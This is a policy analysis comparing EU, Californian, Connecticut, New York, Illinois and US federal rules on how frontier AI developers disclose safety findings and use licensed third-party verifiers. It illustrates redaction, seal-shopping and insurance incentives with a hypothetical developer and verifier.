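The Code splits disclosure into a long version and a short one, much like the SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports from a security examination. The long version goes to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models and can represent people who have never been the developer's customers.

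Signatories must give the Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it internally. They must also provide a Model Report, which sets out a model's risks and safeguards, by the time they put the model on the market. They can redact this report only where national security law requires it. The Office can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest if it believes the signatory is acting in good faith. Signatories must generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

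The Model Report contains information that would be valuable to competitors. It describes every safety measure and its limitations, and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must also explain changes that could alter the overall risk, and the Code's examples include new architectures and more efficient training techniques. Signatories must also keep, for at least ten years, detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and of each evaluation, which the Office can request. The confidentiality rule in Article 78 of the AI Act covers what they send.

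Signatories to the EU's Code have to publish only summaries of their framework and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information". The Code doesn't define that phrase, so it could easily cover pricing plans or an embarrassing delay that wouldn't qualify as a trade secret. Unlike California's law, the Code doesn't require signatories to mark what they removed or explain why. They also don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed under the Code.

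The Code is more demanding about outside evaluation. It expects signatories to have independent external evaluators test each model unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. "Independent" means the evaluators don't depend on the company financially or operationally and reach their conclusions free from its control. A verifier that earned most of its income from Larkfield would have trouble meeting this standard.

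In the Model Report, a signatory must explain why it chose its evaluators, or which exception applied if it used none. It must also include any available reports from them, as far as existing confidentiality obligations permit, and the evaluators must keep control over publishing their findings. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, but the published summary doesn't have to mention that an outside evaluator took part. On this point, Californian readers are entitled to more information than Europeans.

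### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for these companies began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" about how they handle systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

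The Code remains voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into line, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm found it difficult to predict how the Office would use its new powers. Borak (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the Office was expected to start with widespread problems such as safety and security.

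### An evaluation result that reveals a training method

Suppose Tarn tests L-4 before its release and writes in its report to Larkfield:

"Testers obtained prohibited laboratory instructions in 31 of 1,200 attempts. They succeeded in 204 when Larkfield left out the third round of filter training, which uses conversations written by its older model L-3."

The first sentence simply reports a safety result. The second also matters for safety, because it shows how heavily the filter depends on one step, but rivals can learn from it which step to copy.

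If Larkfield published this passage in its Californian transparency report, it could black out the description of the third round as a trade secret. The second sentence would then read, "When Larkfield left out [one training step], they succeeded in 204." Readers would still learn that the filter depends on a single step, and they would learn from a note that the missing words describe a training method. Larkfield would struggle to justify removing the numbers, because competitors couldn't learn from them how to train a model.

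But SB 53 requires only a summary of the results. Larkfield could write that "testers seldom got past the safeguards" and leave out the second sentence without a black bar or note to show the omission. The state wouldn't automatically receive a fuller version, because the quarterly summaries cover only internal use. Tarn would still have its own report, but its contract with Larkfield might stop it from correcting the impression.

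Under the EU Code, Larkfield couldn't black out the passage in the Model Report to protect a trade secret. It might argue that its contract with Tarn prevented it from attaching Tarn's report, but the AI Office could then ask for a detailed description of the evaluation and its results. In the public summary, Larkfield could omit the training method and both numbers without telling readers that anything was missing.

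| Layer | What the public must learn under SB 53 | What the public must learn under the EU Code | What the AI Office can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | How far outside evaluators were involved, but not Tarn's name | Nothing about Tarn | That Tarn tested L-4, and why Larkfield chose it |
| Terms | Larkfield's general approach to using third parties | Nothing about Tarn's fee or access | Tarn's qualifications, and its contract if the Office demands it |
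| Result | A summary, such as "testers seldom got past the safeguards" | A high-level description | 31 successes in 1,200 attempts, or 204 without the third round |
| Evidence | Nothing beyond the summary | Nothing beyond the summary | Tarn's report if confidentiality permits, and a detailed description of the test on request |
| Developer's response | A summary of other steps under the framework | A high-level description of the safeguards | A description of every safeguard and its limitations |

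### Who checks the developer's redactions

In both regimes the developer makes the first decision about what to remove, and it has an interest in removing too much. Unfavourable results often appear beside technical detail, as in Tarn's second sentence, so a developer can use a genuine trade secret to justify deleting an embarrassing result. Readers who see only the published version can't tell whether this has happened.

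SB 53's whistleblower rules offer some protection against improper redactions. Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, and the employer can't forbid this by contract or retaliate. These staff may be the only people outside management who can compare the redacted and unredacted versions. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that abuse the redaction clause.

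SB 53 requires Larkfield to keep the unredacted text but doesn't give California an express right to inspect it, so the usual answer to this worry, that a regulator can demand the original, is fairly weak there. According to *AI Audits*, two bills introduced in 2025, Illinois' HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668, would let the Attorney General see the unredacted version. Both would also have an outside auditor check every year for possible violations of the redaction rules, which would catch some abuses that the Attorney General hadn't thought to investigate.

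The EU has a much stronger check on redactions than California because the AI Office receives the Model Report without having to ask for it. But the Office needs enough staff to review the reports, and its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office as significantly under-resourced and cites Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

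A regulator also needs to know what to ask for. 高 reported that after the Hugging Face hack, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a complaints tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An outsider could use the complaints tool to challenge a suspicious summary, but would have little evidence, because the Code doesn't require developers to show where they cut something.

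Even if the AI Office were diligent, the public would have to rely on its judgement. The Office might compare the two versions and decide that Larkfield had hidden too much, but the Code's rule on public summaries doesn't provide for it to review removals. Confidentiality would also limit what the Office could tell anyone. As with bank examinations, the findings could have consequences for the company without the public ever learning what they were.

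California requires developers to include a note about each redaction but not to send the state the original, while the EU has them send the original to its regulator without requiring the note. A verification programme could require both. When a developer publishes only a summary, the programme could also have the verifier read the full text and state publicly whether anything left out would change the conclusion. METR, which has reviewed redacted risk reports, already does some of this.

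## Proposals for licensed verifiers that certify AI developers

Under both the Californian and the European rules, developers write their own safety summaries, and outsiders have little way to check them. Some American lawmakers want government-licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to do the checking. In the original proposal, a developer that passed would earn a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. The laws and bills that followed differ on whether developers must take part, and under most of them the public would learn little about the results.

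### How a market in verifiers would work

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". As Weil (2026) summarises it in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, governments would license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, proposed a voluntary version. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, it would shield developers from liability for customers' misuse of their models if the developers opted in and met a private body's standards. Fathom, a non-profit group, turned Ball's proposal into model legislation.

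Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that the government first decide on outcomes, meaning safety goals or acceptable levels of risk. Suppose it decides that an AI model must not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Each licensed IVO then devises its own test for that outcome. One IVO, Tarn, might have testers make 1,200 attempts to obtain prohibited instructions and allow no more than 12 successes. A rival might watch students attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. The developer Larkfield chooses one of these IVOs, and if its model L-4 passes, it can display a "gold standard" seal. The IVO withdraws the seal if L-4 later falls below the standard, and the state withdraws the licence of any IVO that loses its independence from the industry.

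Supporters of this arrangement argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that any test written into law would soon be out of date. Tarn could revise its test within weeks. Fathom expects competition to produce a "race to the top", because a seal that people trust would help a developer win customers.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports compulsory verification for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, and voluntary verification for ordinary injuries and property damage.

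### How California's SB 813 lost its certificate

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, AI developers could have used a certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except those for intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The Attorney General would have appointed the certifiers but couldn't have changed their plans. The certifiers would have audited their own independence and reported annually to the Legislature and the Attorney General. The committee also noted that Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

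Legislators weakened the legal protection within weeks. By May 2025, a certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, as the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025) explains. In the January 2026 version, a new state commission would have chosen the IVOs. Developers could have applied to the IVOs for voluntary certification and would then have been monitored, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

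By July the bill had two tiers of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for IVOs to apply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records objections from business groups. The trade group TechNet feared that each state would write its own version of best practice and that these versions might be incompatible. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI.

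Governor Newsom signed a much smaller bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not provide for a commission, certificates or a liability shield. It allows a court to treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate passed the January version by 31 votes to 7 and accepted the final version by 39 to 0, perhaps because the final version contained little that senators would oppose.

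No developer has to hire an IVO under the new law. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for becoming one, and must publish them with a statement that the state isn't endorsing any AI system. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report that summarises its methods and describes relevant changes in its governance and funding. It may redact the report on the same grounds as a developer under SB 53, but must explain the redactions in any published version. The IVO doesn't have to mention any developer in the report, so a developer could hire an IVO, get a terrible result and not disclose it.

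A companion law signed the same day creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may examine the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state will publish each auditor's name, qualifications and procedures, except for trade secrets in the procedures. The law also bars auditors from reviewing their own work, a conflict of interest that Desai had warned about.

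The auditor's report must contain the results, the documents needed to support them and suggested remedies for any faults. It must also list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. Outsiders would find all of this useful, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company it audited. California will therefore have no public list of verified developers, although it will have one of verifiers.

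### Connecticut's undefined duty of transparency

Connecticut enacted a voluntary pilot on 27 May 2026 as part of a wider AI law (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*). *Substitute Senate Bill No. 5* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030.

The pilot's statute leaves much of the work of setting safety outcomes to the verifiers, although Fathom says that the state sets them. Each applicant proposes the risks it will check, its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, and numerical targets. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant, and signs a memorandum with each IVO that sets the scope and minimum auditing standards. Connecticut could end up with five definitions of "safe enough", so a reader would need to know which one a developer had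 met.

A developer can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it for an injury or property damage of the kind the IVO checked for. It can't use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

The pilot includes the only express duty on developers to take part publicly. Every memorandum must require them to participate "in a manner that is transparent to the public", a phrase the statute doesn't define. Larkfield might try to comply with one line on its website saying that it takes part in Connecticut's AI verification pilot. At the other extreme, the department could require Larkfield to publish its agreement with Tarn, the findings, the evidence and the repairs.

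The word "manner" suggests that a bare announcement isn't enough, because it would reveal that Larkfield takes part but not how. The department has wide discretion, though, and could settle the question by listing the required disclosures in the memoranda. The IVOs send their annual reports to the department, but the pilot's rules don't require anyone to publish them. The department must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and one suggested criterion is how much industry took part, so officials who want a popular pilot may hesitate to ask for much disclosure.

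Ohio's HB 628 would keep the link between verification and liability protection that California dropped. The Attorney General would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and verification would be voluntary, but developers might seek it for protection against civil liability, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note*. Virginia has ordered a study of the model.

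### What the federal draft would make public

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require verification of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would license the independent verification organisations (IVOs). A successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July, and a New York bill would also require outside verification.

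According to the California Assembly committee's summary of the draft, large developers would have to retain an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff and records. The IVO would check whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. If it found a breach or an imminent threat, it would notify the US Attorney General and participating states, which could go to court.

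Large developers would publish their safety frameworks, and all frontier developers would publish transparency reports, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The audit results would go to CAISI, which would periodically publish a summary of the combined findings. If CAISI reported that three of eight developers had poor protection against model theft, readers couldn't tell which three. The five with good protection would also be under suspicion, which would give them a reason to publish their own results, but the draft's summary rule wouldn't require the other three to do so.

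| | Must developers take part? | What the developer must publish | What the verifier must publish | What the government must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Nothing about its audit | No audit results | Criteria for IVOs, and a register of auditors from 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Undefined, but it must take part transparently | Nothing expressly; it reports to the department | Nothing expressly about individual developers |
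| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework and transparency reports | Its results go to CAISI | Combined findings |

Illinois' SB 315 requires more public disclosure without making developers publish the whole audit. Large frontier developers must undergo an outside audit every year and publish a high-level summary of the findings, while state officials can see the full report. The auditors don't need an IVO licence. The summary may be as selective as one under SB 53, but every large frontier developer must publish one.

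### Why a seal alone can mislead

Suppose 100 developers seek a seal and 60 of them have safeguards that meet the state's standard, but outsiders don't know which 60. A verifier passes 95% of the developers that meet the standard and 20% of those that don't. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

If every developer makes one attempt, 57 sound developers and 8 unsound ones get a seal. A reader who sees a seal can be about 88% confident that the developer is sound, because 57 of the 65 developers with seals are.

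If a developer that fails can quietly go to a second verifier and then a third, and each verifier errs independently, an unsound developer fails all three with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, and so has a 48.8% chance of getting a seal. On average, 19.5 of the 40 unsound developers get one, as do nearly all 60 sound developers. The chance that a sealed developer is sound falls to about 75%, although each verifier is just as strict as before. If developers could try all five of the IVOs that Connecticut may approve, it would fall to 69%, compared with 60% for all developers, sealed or not.

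The damage comes from hiding the failures. If readers could see each developer's history, they could tell apart three groups that carry the same seal:

| History behind the seal | Sound developers | Unsound developers | Chance that the developer is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 57 | 8 | 88% |
| Failed once, then passed | 2.9 | 6.4 | 31% |
| Failed twice, then passed | 0.1 | 5.1 | 3% |
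| Any of these, with the history hidden | 60 | 19.5 | 75% |

The last figure is an average of very different cases. Customers place far too much trust in developers that passed on their third attempt and too little in those that passed on their first.

This calculation overstates the harm from undisclosed retries if verifiers use similar tests, because a developer that fails one will then often fail the next. It also assumes that developers change nothing between attempts. If Larkfield failed, retrained its filter and then passed, 31% would be much too low, and readers would need to know about the repair as well as the failure.

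Developers can also seek out a lenient verifier. Suppose one verifier is known to be easy and passes 60% of unsound developers. If every developer goes there first, 57 sound and 24 unsound developers pass at the first attempt, so only about 70% of those with a seal are sound. A list of failed attempts wouldn't reveal this, but each verifier's pass rate might, especially when compared with the later safety record of the developers it passed.

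### A public register and the fear of deterring volunteers

A public register could prevent most undisclosed repeat attempts at certification. It would need to list applications, because developers could otherwise hide their attempts. It would also need to list failures and, as ANAB's directory does, withdrawn applications. If it left out withdrawals, developers that expected to fail would withdraw first, and the register would soon show very few failures.

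All the verifiers would have to use the same register. If Tarn recorded Larkfield's failure on its own website and a rival later certified L-4, a reader of the certificate might not think to check Tarn's site. A state that licenses IVOs could run the register and make reporting to it a condition of the licence. Connecticut could write this into its memoranda without a new law.

Developers would probably object to having their failures published. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked for AI auditors to have a duty of confidentiality covering "shareholder interests" as well as trade secrets. Publishing a failure could hurt shareholders without revealing a trade secret.

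The better objection is that companies may not volunteer if they risk failing publicly. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a February 2026 workshop where panellists said that demand for verification was already weak. In the example, a sound developer has a 5% chance of failing its first attempt. Larkfield's managers might be confident in L-4 and still decide that a seal few customers ask about is not worth that risk.

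The deterrent would be much stronger for unsound developers, which fail 80% of the time. If half of them stayed away and all the sound ones still came, 57 sound and 4 unsound developers would pass at the first attempt, and the seal would be 93% reliable. But verification is also meant to get faults fixed, and a verifier could have found faults in the 20 developers that stayed away and helped to fix them.

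A voluntary programme could therefore publish applications immediately but give developers time to fix faults before it publishes a failure, with a much shorter deadline than the PCAOB's. If Larkfield fixed L-4 within, say, 60 days, the register could read "certified at the second attempt, after changes to the filter". This would be less embarrassing for Larkfield and more useful to readers than an entry that recorded only the failure. The register would also show any application Larkfield made to another verifier during those 60 days. A compulsory programme has less reason to wait, because developers cannot opt out.

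### What existing marks reveal

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best-known private certifier, and its safety mark appears on billions of products. The mark on a toaster essentially means that the toaster passed UL's tests. Weil argues that this works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want the tests to be serious. Many people AI could harm aren't customers, so they have much less influence on what a developer buys from a verifier.

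UL also offers a transparency rating for AI, which grades how well a company discloses information about its system. A dangerous system with excellent documentation could still score well, so readers need to know what a mark measures as well as who awarded it.

Singapore's AI Verify gives companies a framework and software for testing their own systems. It produces a report instead of a pass or fail, and the company can share this report with customers or the public. Readers can learn much more from the report than from a seal, but the company runs the tests and decides who sees the results. A later Singaporean pilot brought in outside testers and published case studies of their work. Other companies can learn how to test from these, but the case studies don't replace a register because they cover only the pilot's participants.

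### Whether insurers should choose the verifiers

A register can expose a developer that shops around, but it doesn't remove the verifier's reason to be lenient. Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so an agency that gave strict ratings could lose business. SB 813 bars an IVO from accepting fees that depend on its findings, but Tarn would still know that Larkfield might take next year's work elsewhere. Weil thinks legal protection would make the problem worse, because developers would do whatever earned them that protection and neglect other ways to reduce risk.

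Supporters of IVOs expect the government to revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil replies that a government able to recognise lenient technical judgements could have done much of the verification itself. This is mostly right, but officials need less expertise to notice that one verifier passes nearly everyone, or that models it passed keep causing harm. They could then hire experts to investigate that verifier. However, this evidence takes time to build up and might come too late for a catastrophic risk.

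Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would judge how safe each developer was and could hire Tarn to help. Tarn would then be working for a company that loses money if Tarn is wrong. UL began this way in 1894, backed by fire insurers that had to pay for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment.

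Suppose an insurer covers Larkfield for $2 billion, and there is a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer needs to charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If a careless verifier persuades the insurer that the chance is only 0.2%, it might charge $4 million and lose an average of $16 million a year, so it has a strong reason to replace the verifier. The insurer could also require Larkfield to fix a weakness as a condition of cover, and reassess the policy when Larkfield starts a major training run.

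This reasoning doesn't hold for the largest disasters. If L-4 helped someone start a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, an insurer with $10 billion would go bankrupt after paying 1% of the damage, so it has no financial reason to care about the other 99%. Weil acknowledges this, and proposes that the government continue to oversee extreme risks directly and that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them. Weil also argues that many precautions, such as better security against model theft, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic risks.

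Advocates of IVOs generally see insurance as a complement to their model. Fathom lists access to insurance among the rewards for developers that volunteer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends licensed IVOs in its plan to repair the AI insurance market. It warns that insurers lack the data on the frequency and size of losses that they need to set prices, and that they have begun adding AI exclusions to their policies. Weil counters that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses, and can charge more when they are unsure. But a law can't make insurers offer cover at a price developers can afford, and Weil accepts that some developers might have to slow down or change direction as a result.

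Fathom's main answer to conflicts of interest is licensing. Fathom criticised OpenAI's plan to let developers hire their own auditors because the plan lacked a government-licensed group of evaluators with rules on financial independence. It also concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. This matters because Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for the catastrophic risks where a lenient verifier could do the most harm.

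Developers could also pay into a common fund that hires the verifiers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that an independent non-profit run it, and Anthropic has also proposed pooled funding. If the fund also assigned the verifiers, Larkfield couldn't choose a lenient one or drop a strict one. This would address Weil's complaint more directly than a ban on fees that depend on the result, and it wouldn't require anyone to estimate the monetary cost of a pandemic.

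The public would learn nothing from insurance or a common fund alone. An insurer has good reason to learn about L-4's weaknesses and to keep its findings from rival insurers. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. American insurers already file their rates with state regulators, so the idea would be familiar to them. If Larkfield's insurer had to publish its assessment, outsiders could compare it with the seal on Larkfield's website.

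## Bills in New York and the US Congress that would require outside verification

Bills in New York and Congress would require the largest AI developers to let an outsider check their safety work and to make some of the findings public, as an Illinois law already does. The schemes in California and Connecticut are voluntary. The New York bills would have the verifier write the public summary, whereas the Illinois law and the main federal bill leave the public version to the developer.

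### What the RAISE Act already requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the amended act treats a company as a large frontier developer if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

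Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But most promises in a framework concern work inside the company, and the act doesn't require an outsider to check whether the company did that work.

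### What the two New York bills would add

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S10373 on 15 May 2026. The bill would require every large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" each year to report on whether the developer had followed its framework (New York State Senate, 2026). An identical bill, A11636, has been in the Assembly since 29 July (New York State Assembly, 2026). The Senate bill was to go to the Committee on Internet and Technology, and the Assembly bill went to the Committee on Science and Technology. The legislature's two-year term ends this month, so unless both houses pass the bill before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

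Almost any person or firm could be a verifier, except an affiliate of a large frontier developer. The verifier and the developer couldn't hold a financial stake in each other, and the verifier's fee couldn't depend on its findings. From January 2029, developers could hire only verifiers that the state office had accredited for their expertise and handling of conflicts of interest. The office could also bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with frontier developers for a period after they leave. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so the verifier would still have the incentive to be lenient that Weil criticises.

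The verifier's report would have to assess:

- whether the developer complied with its framework, with any instances of noncompliance
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can judge compliance
- whether the developer's redactions in its published safety documents were lawful
- whether its statements about catastrophic risk, to the public or to government, are inconsistent with the verifier's findings

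The last three items address weaknesses in California's rules. A developer gains less from writing vague promises if a verifier has to point them out every year. It also gains less from an improper redaction, because the verifier would receive the unredacted documents and compare the two versions. Michigan's HB 4668, a 2025 bill, includes a similar yearly check on redactions. The item on public statements would cover misleading summaries and even an interview in which the chief executive said the company always follows its framework.

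The verifier would also get everything the developer had sent to the state office, and any other material reasonably necessary for the assessment. By July 2028 the office would have to specify how much access is enough.

However, the verifier would measure the developer only against the developer's own framework. If Larkfield promised very little and kept its promises, Tarn would have to give it a clean report. Tarn could criticise a promise for being unclear, but the bill doesn't require it to judge whether a clear promise is a good one, or to test any model.

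### One skipped test under the New York bills

Larkfield promises in its framework that biologists will test every new model before release to see whether it helps novices plan dangerous experiments. It releases L-5 without this test because its managers think the model is too similar to L-4 to need one. Tarn is the verifier that year.

| Date | Event | Who can learn of the skipped test |
|---|---|---|
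| 10 January | Larkfield releases L-5 | The staff who made the decision |
| 20 April | Tarn asks for the test results and finds that there are none | Tarn |
| 1 June | Tarn completes its report | Larkfield's management, and the state office or Attorney General if they ask to inspect the report |
| By 31 July | Tarn publishes a summary | The public, if the summary mentions the test |
| By 15 August | Larkfield links to the summary from its website | Visitors to the website |

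The public would wait more than six months after the release, and could easily wait longer. If Tarn had finished its previous report the day before Larkfield released L-5, the next report might not be ready for a year, and the summary could take another 60 days.

The state might not find out any sooner. Larkfield would have to keep the full report for five years and let officials inspect it on request, but it wouldn't have to send them a copy or tell them that Tarn had found something. Officials who routinely asked for every report in June would learn of the skipped test then. Otherwise they would probably read about it in the summary at the same time as the public.

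The summary couldn't contain information that would jeopardise Larkfield's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. None of these is a good reason to leave out the skipped test. Knowing that Larkfield failed to run it wouldn't help a rival build anything. Tarn wouldn't be telling terrorists how to misuse L-5, and an untested model isn't necessarily a weak one, though Larkfield might argue that the news would encourage them to try it.

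The bigger danger is that Tarn writes a summary too general to mention the test. For example, it could accurately write that "Larkfield complied with its framework in most respects." Under the bill, the state office would decide what a summary must contain and what a verifier may redact, but it would have until July 2028 to do so, and Tarn could publish its first summaries before then. The bill itself doesn't require a note about omissions like the one SB 53 requires when a developer redacts a document.

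Even so, Tarn would write and publish the summary, which is better than having Larkfield do it. Larkfield would have good reason to press for gentle wording, because skipping the test was a breach of the RAISE Act and Tarn's report would be evidence of it. The bill doesn't forbid a contract that lets Larkfield comment on drafts. It would be better if the office's rules stopped such a contract from giving Larkfield editorial control.

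Larkfield might run the missing test in May and find that L-5 is safe. Readers and Larkfield's customers would want to know this, but the bill doesn't require either company to report what happened after the finding.

### How Illinois and the FRONTIER Act handle the auditor's report

Of these measures, only Illinois' SB 315 is already law. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and its yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor gets unredacted documents but may have to follow the developer's confidentiality rules, and must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency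 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

In Illinois, then, Larkfield would describe its own skipped test. It would probably be tempted to call it a minor departure from internal procedure.

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, would make developers publish more than a summary. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The July text provides for two kinds of outside check (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

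The bill would require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit of whether they complied with their framework. It defines them as companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would have to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The report would have to cover material departures from the framework, the reasons for them, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. If Larkfield played down the skipped test in its summary, readers could look it up in the report.

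Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, a model's risks are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh them. The IVO would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would again have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

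| | What the public gets | Who prepares it | Deadline | Who can see the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York bills | A summary | The verifier | 60 days after the report is complete | The state office and Attorney General, on request |
| Illinois' SB 315 | A high-level summary | The developer | 30 days after the developer receives the report | State officials |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | A high-level summary and the redacted report | The developer | 30 days after the developer receives the report | The Commerce Department |
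| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | A high-level summary and the redacted report | The developer | 30 days after the developer receives the report | The Commerce Department automatically, and the US Attorney General on request |

The July text lets developers redact an assessment to protect much the same things as SB 53, as well as their "risk-prevention mechanisms". This addition makes sense because a published description of a filter can help people evade it, but the phrase could cover nearly everything a reader would want to know about how the developer prevents disasters. However, developers may redact only as much as is reasonably necessary, and they must describe and justify what they remove.

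The bill also lets the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general ask the Commerce Department to review a developer's redactions if they think it has removed too much from an IVO's assessment. The department has 30 days to decide and can read the original in private. Breaking the publication rules could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. Journalists and researchers can't request a review themselves, but they could try to persuade a state attorney general to do so.

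The bill is unclear about who would see the full yearly compliance audit. One clause gives the Commerce Department and the US Attorney General access to a redacted report. Another requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of any publication it redacts. The department would therefore get the full audit, but the Attorney General might not.

The public version of an IVO assessment would also leave out any follow-up. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any faults, and the IVO would have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The plan and the IVO's judgement would go to the Commerce Department, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish them. The same is true of supplemental reports, which an IVO must submit within seven days if it decides that an earlier assessment no longer holds. A favourable assessment could therefore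 stay on Larkfield's website for months after the IVO had told the government that it was out of date. Requiring the developer to mark such an assessment as withdrawn would not disclose any confidential information.

### The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking. The revision matters for New York because the July text would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing, as the Foundation for American Innovation pointed out. None of the three main federal proposals would now override stronger state laws.

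Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would also use IVOs, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The public could therefore infer, without any report, that a model on sale had passed. A model that failed might never appear, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had failed, withdrawn or changed its plans.

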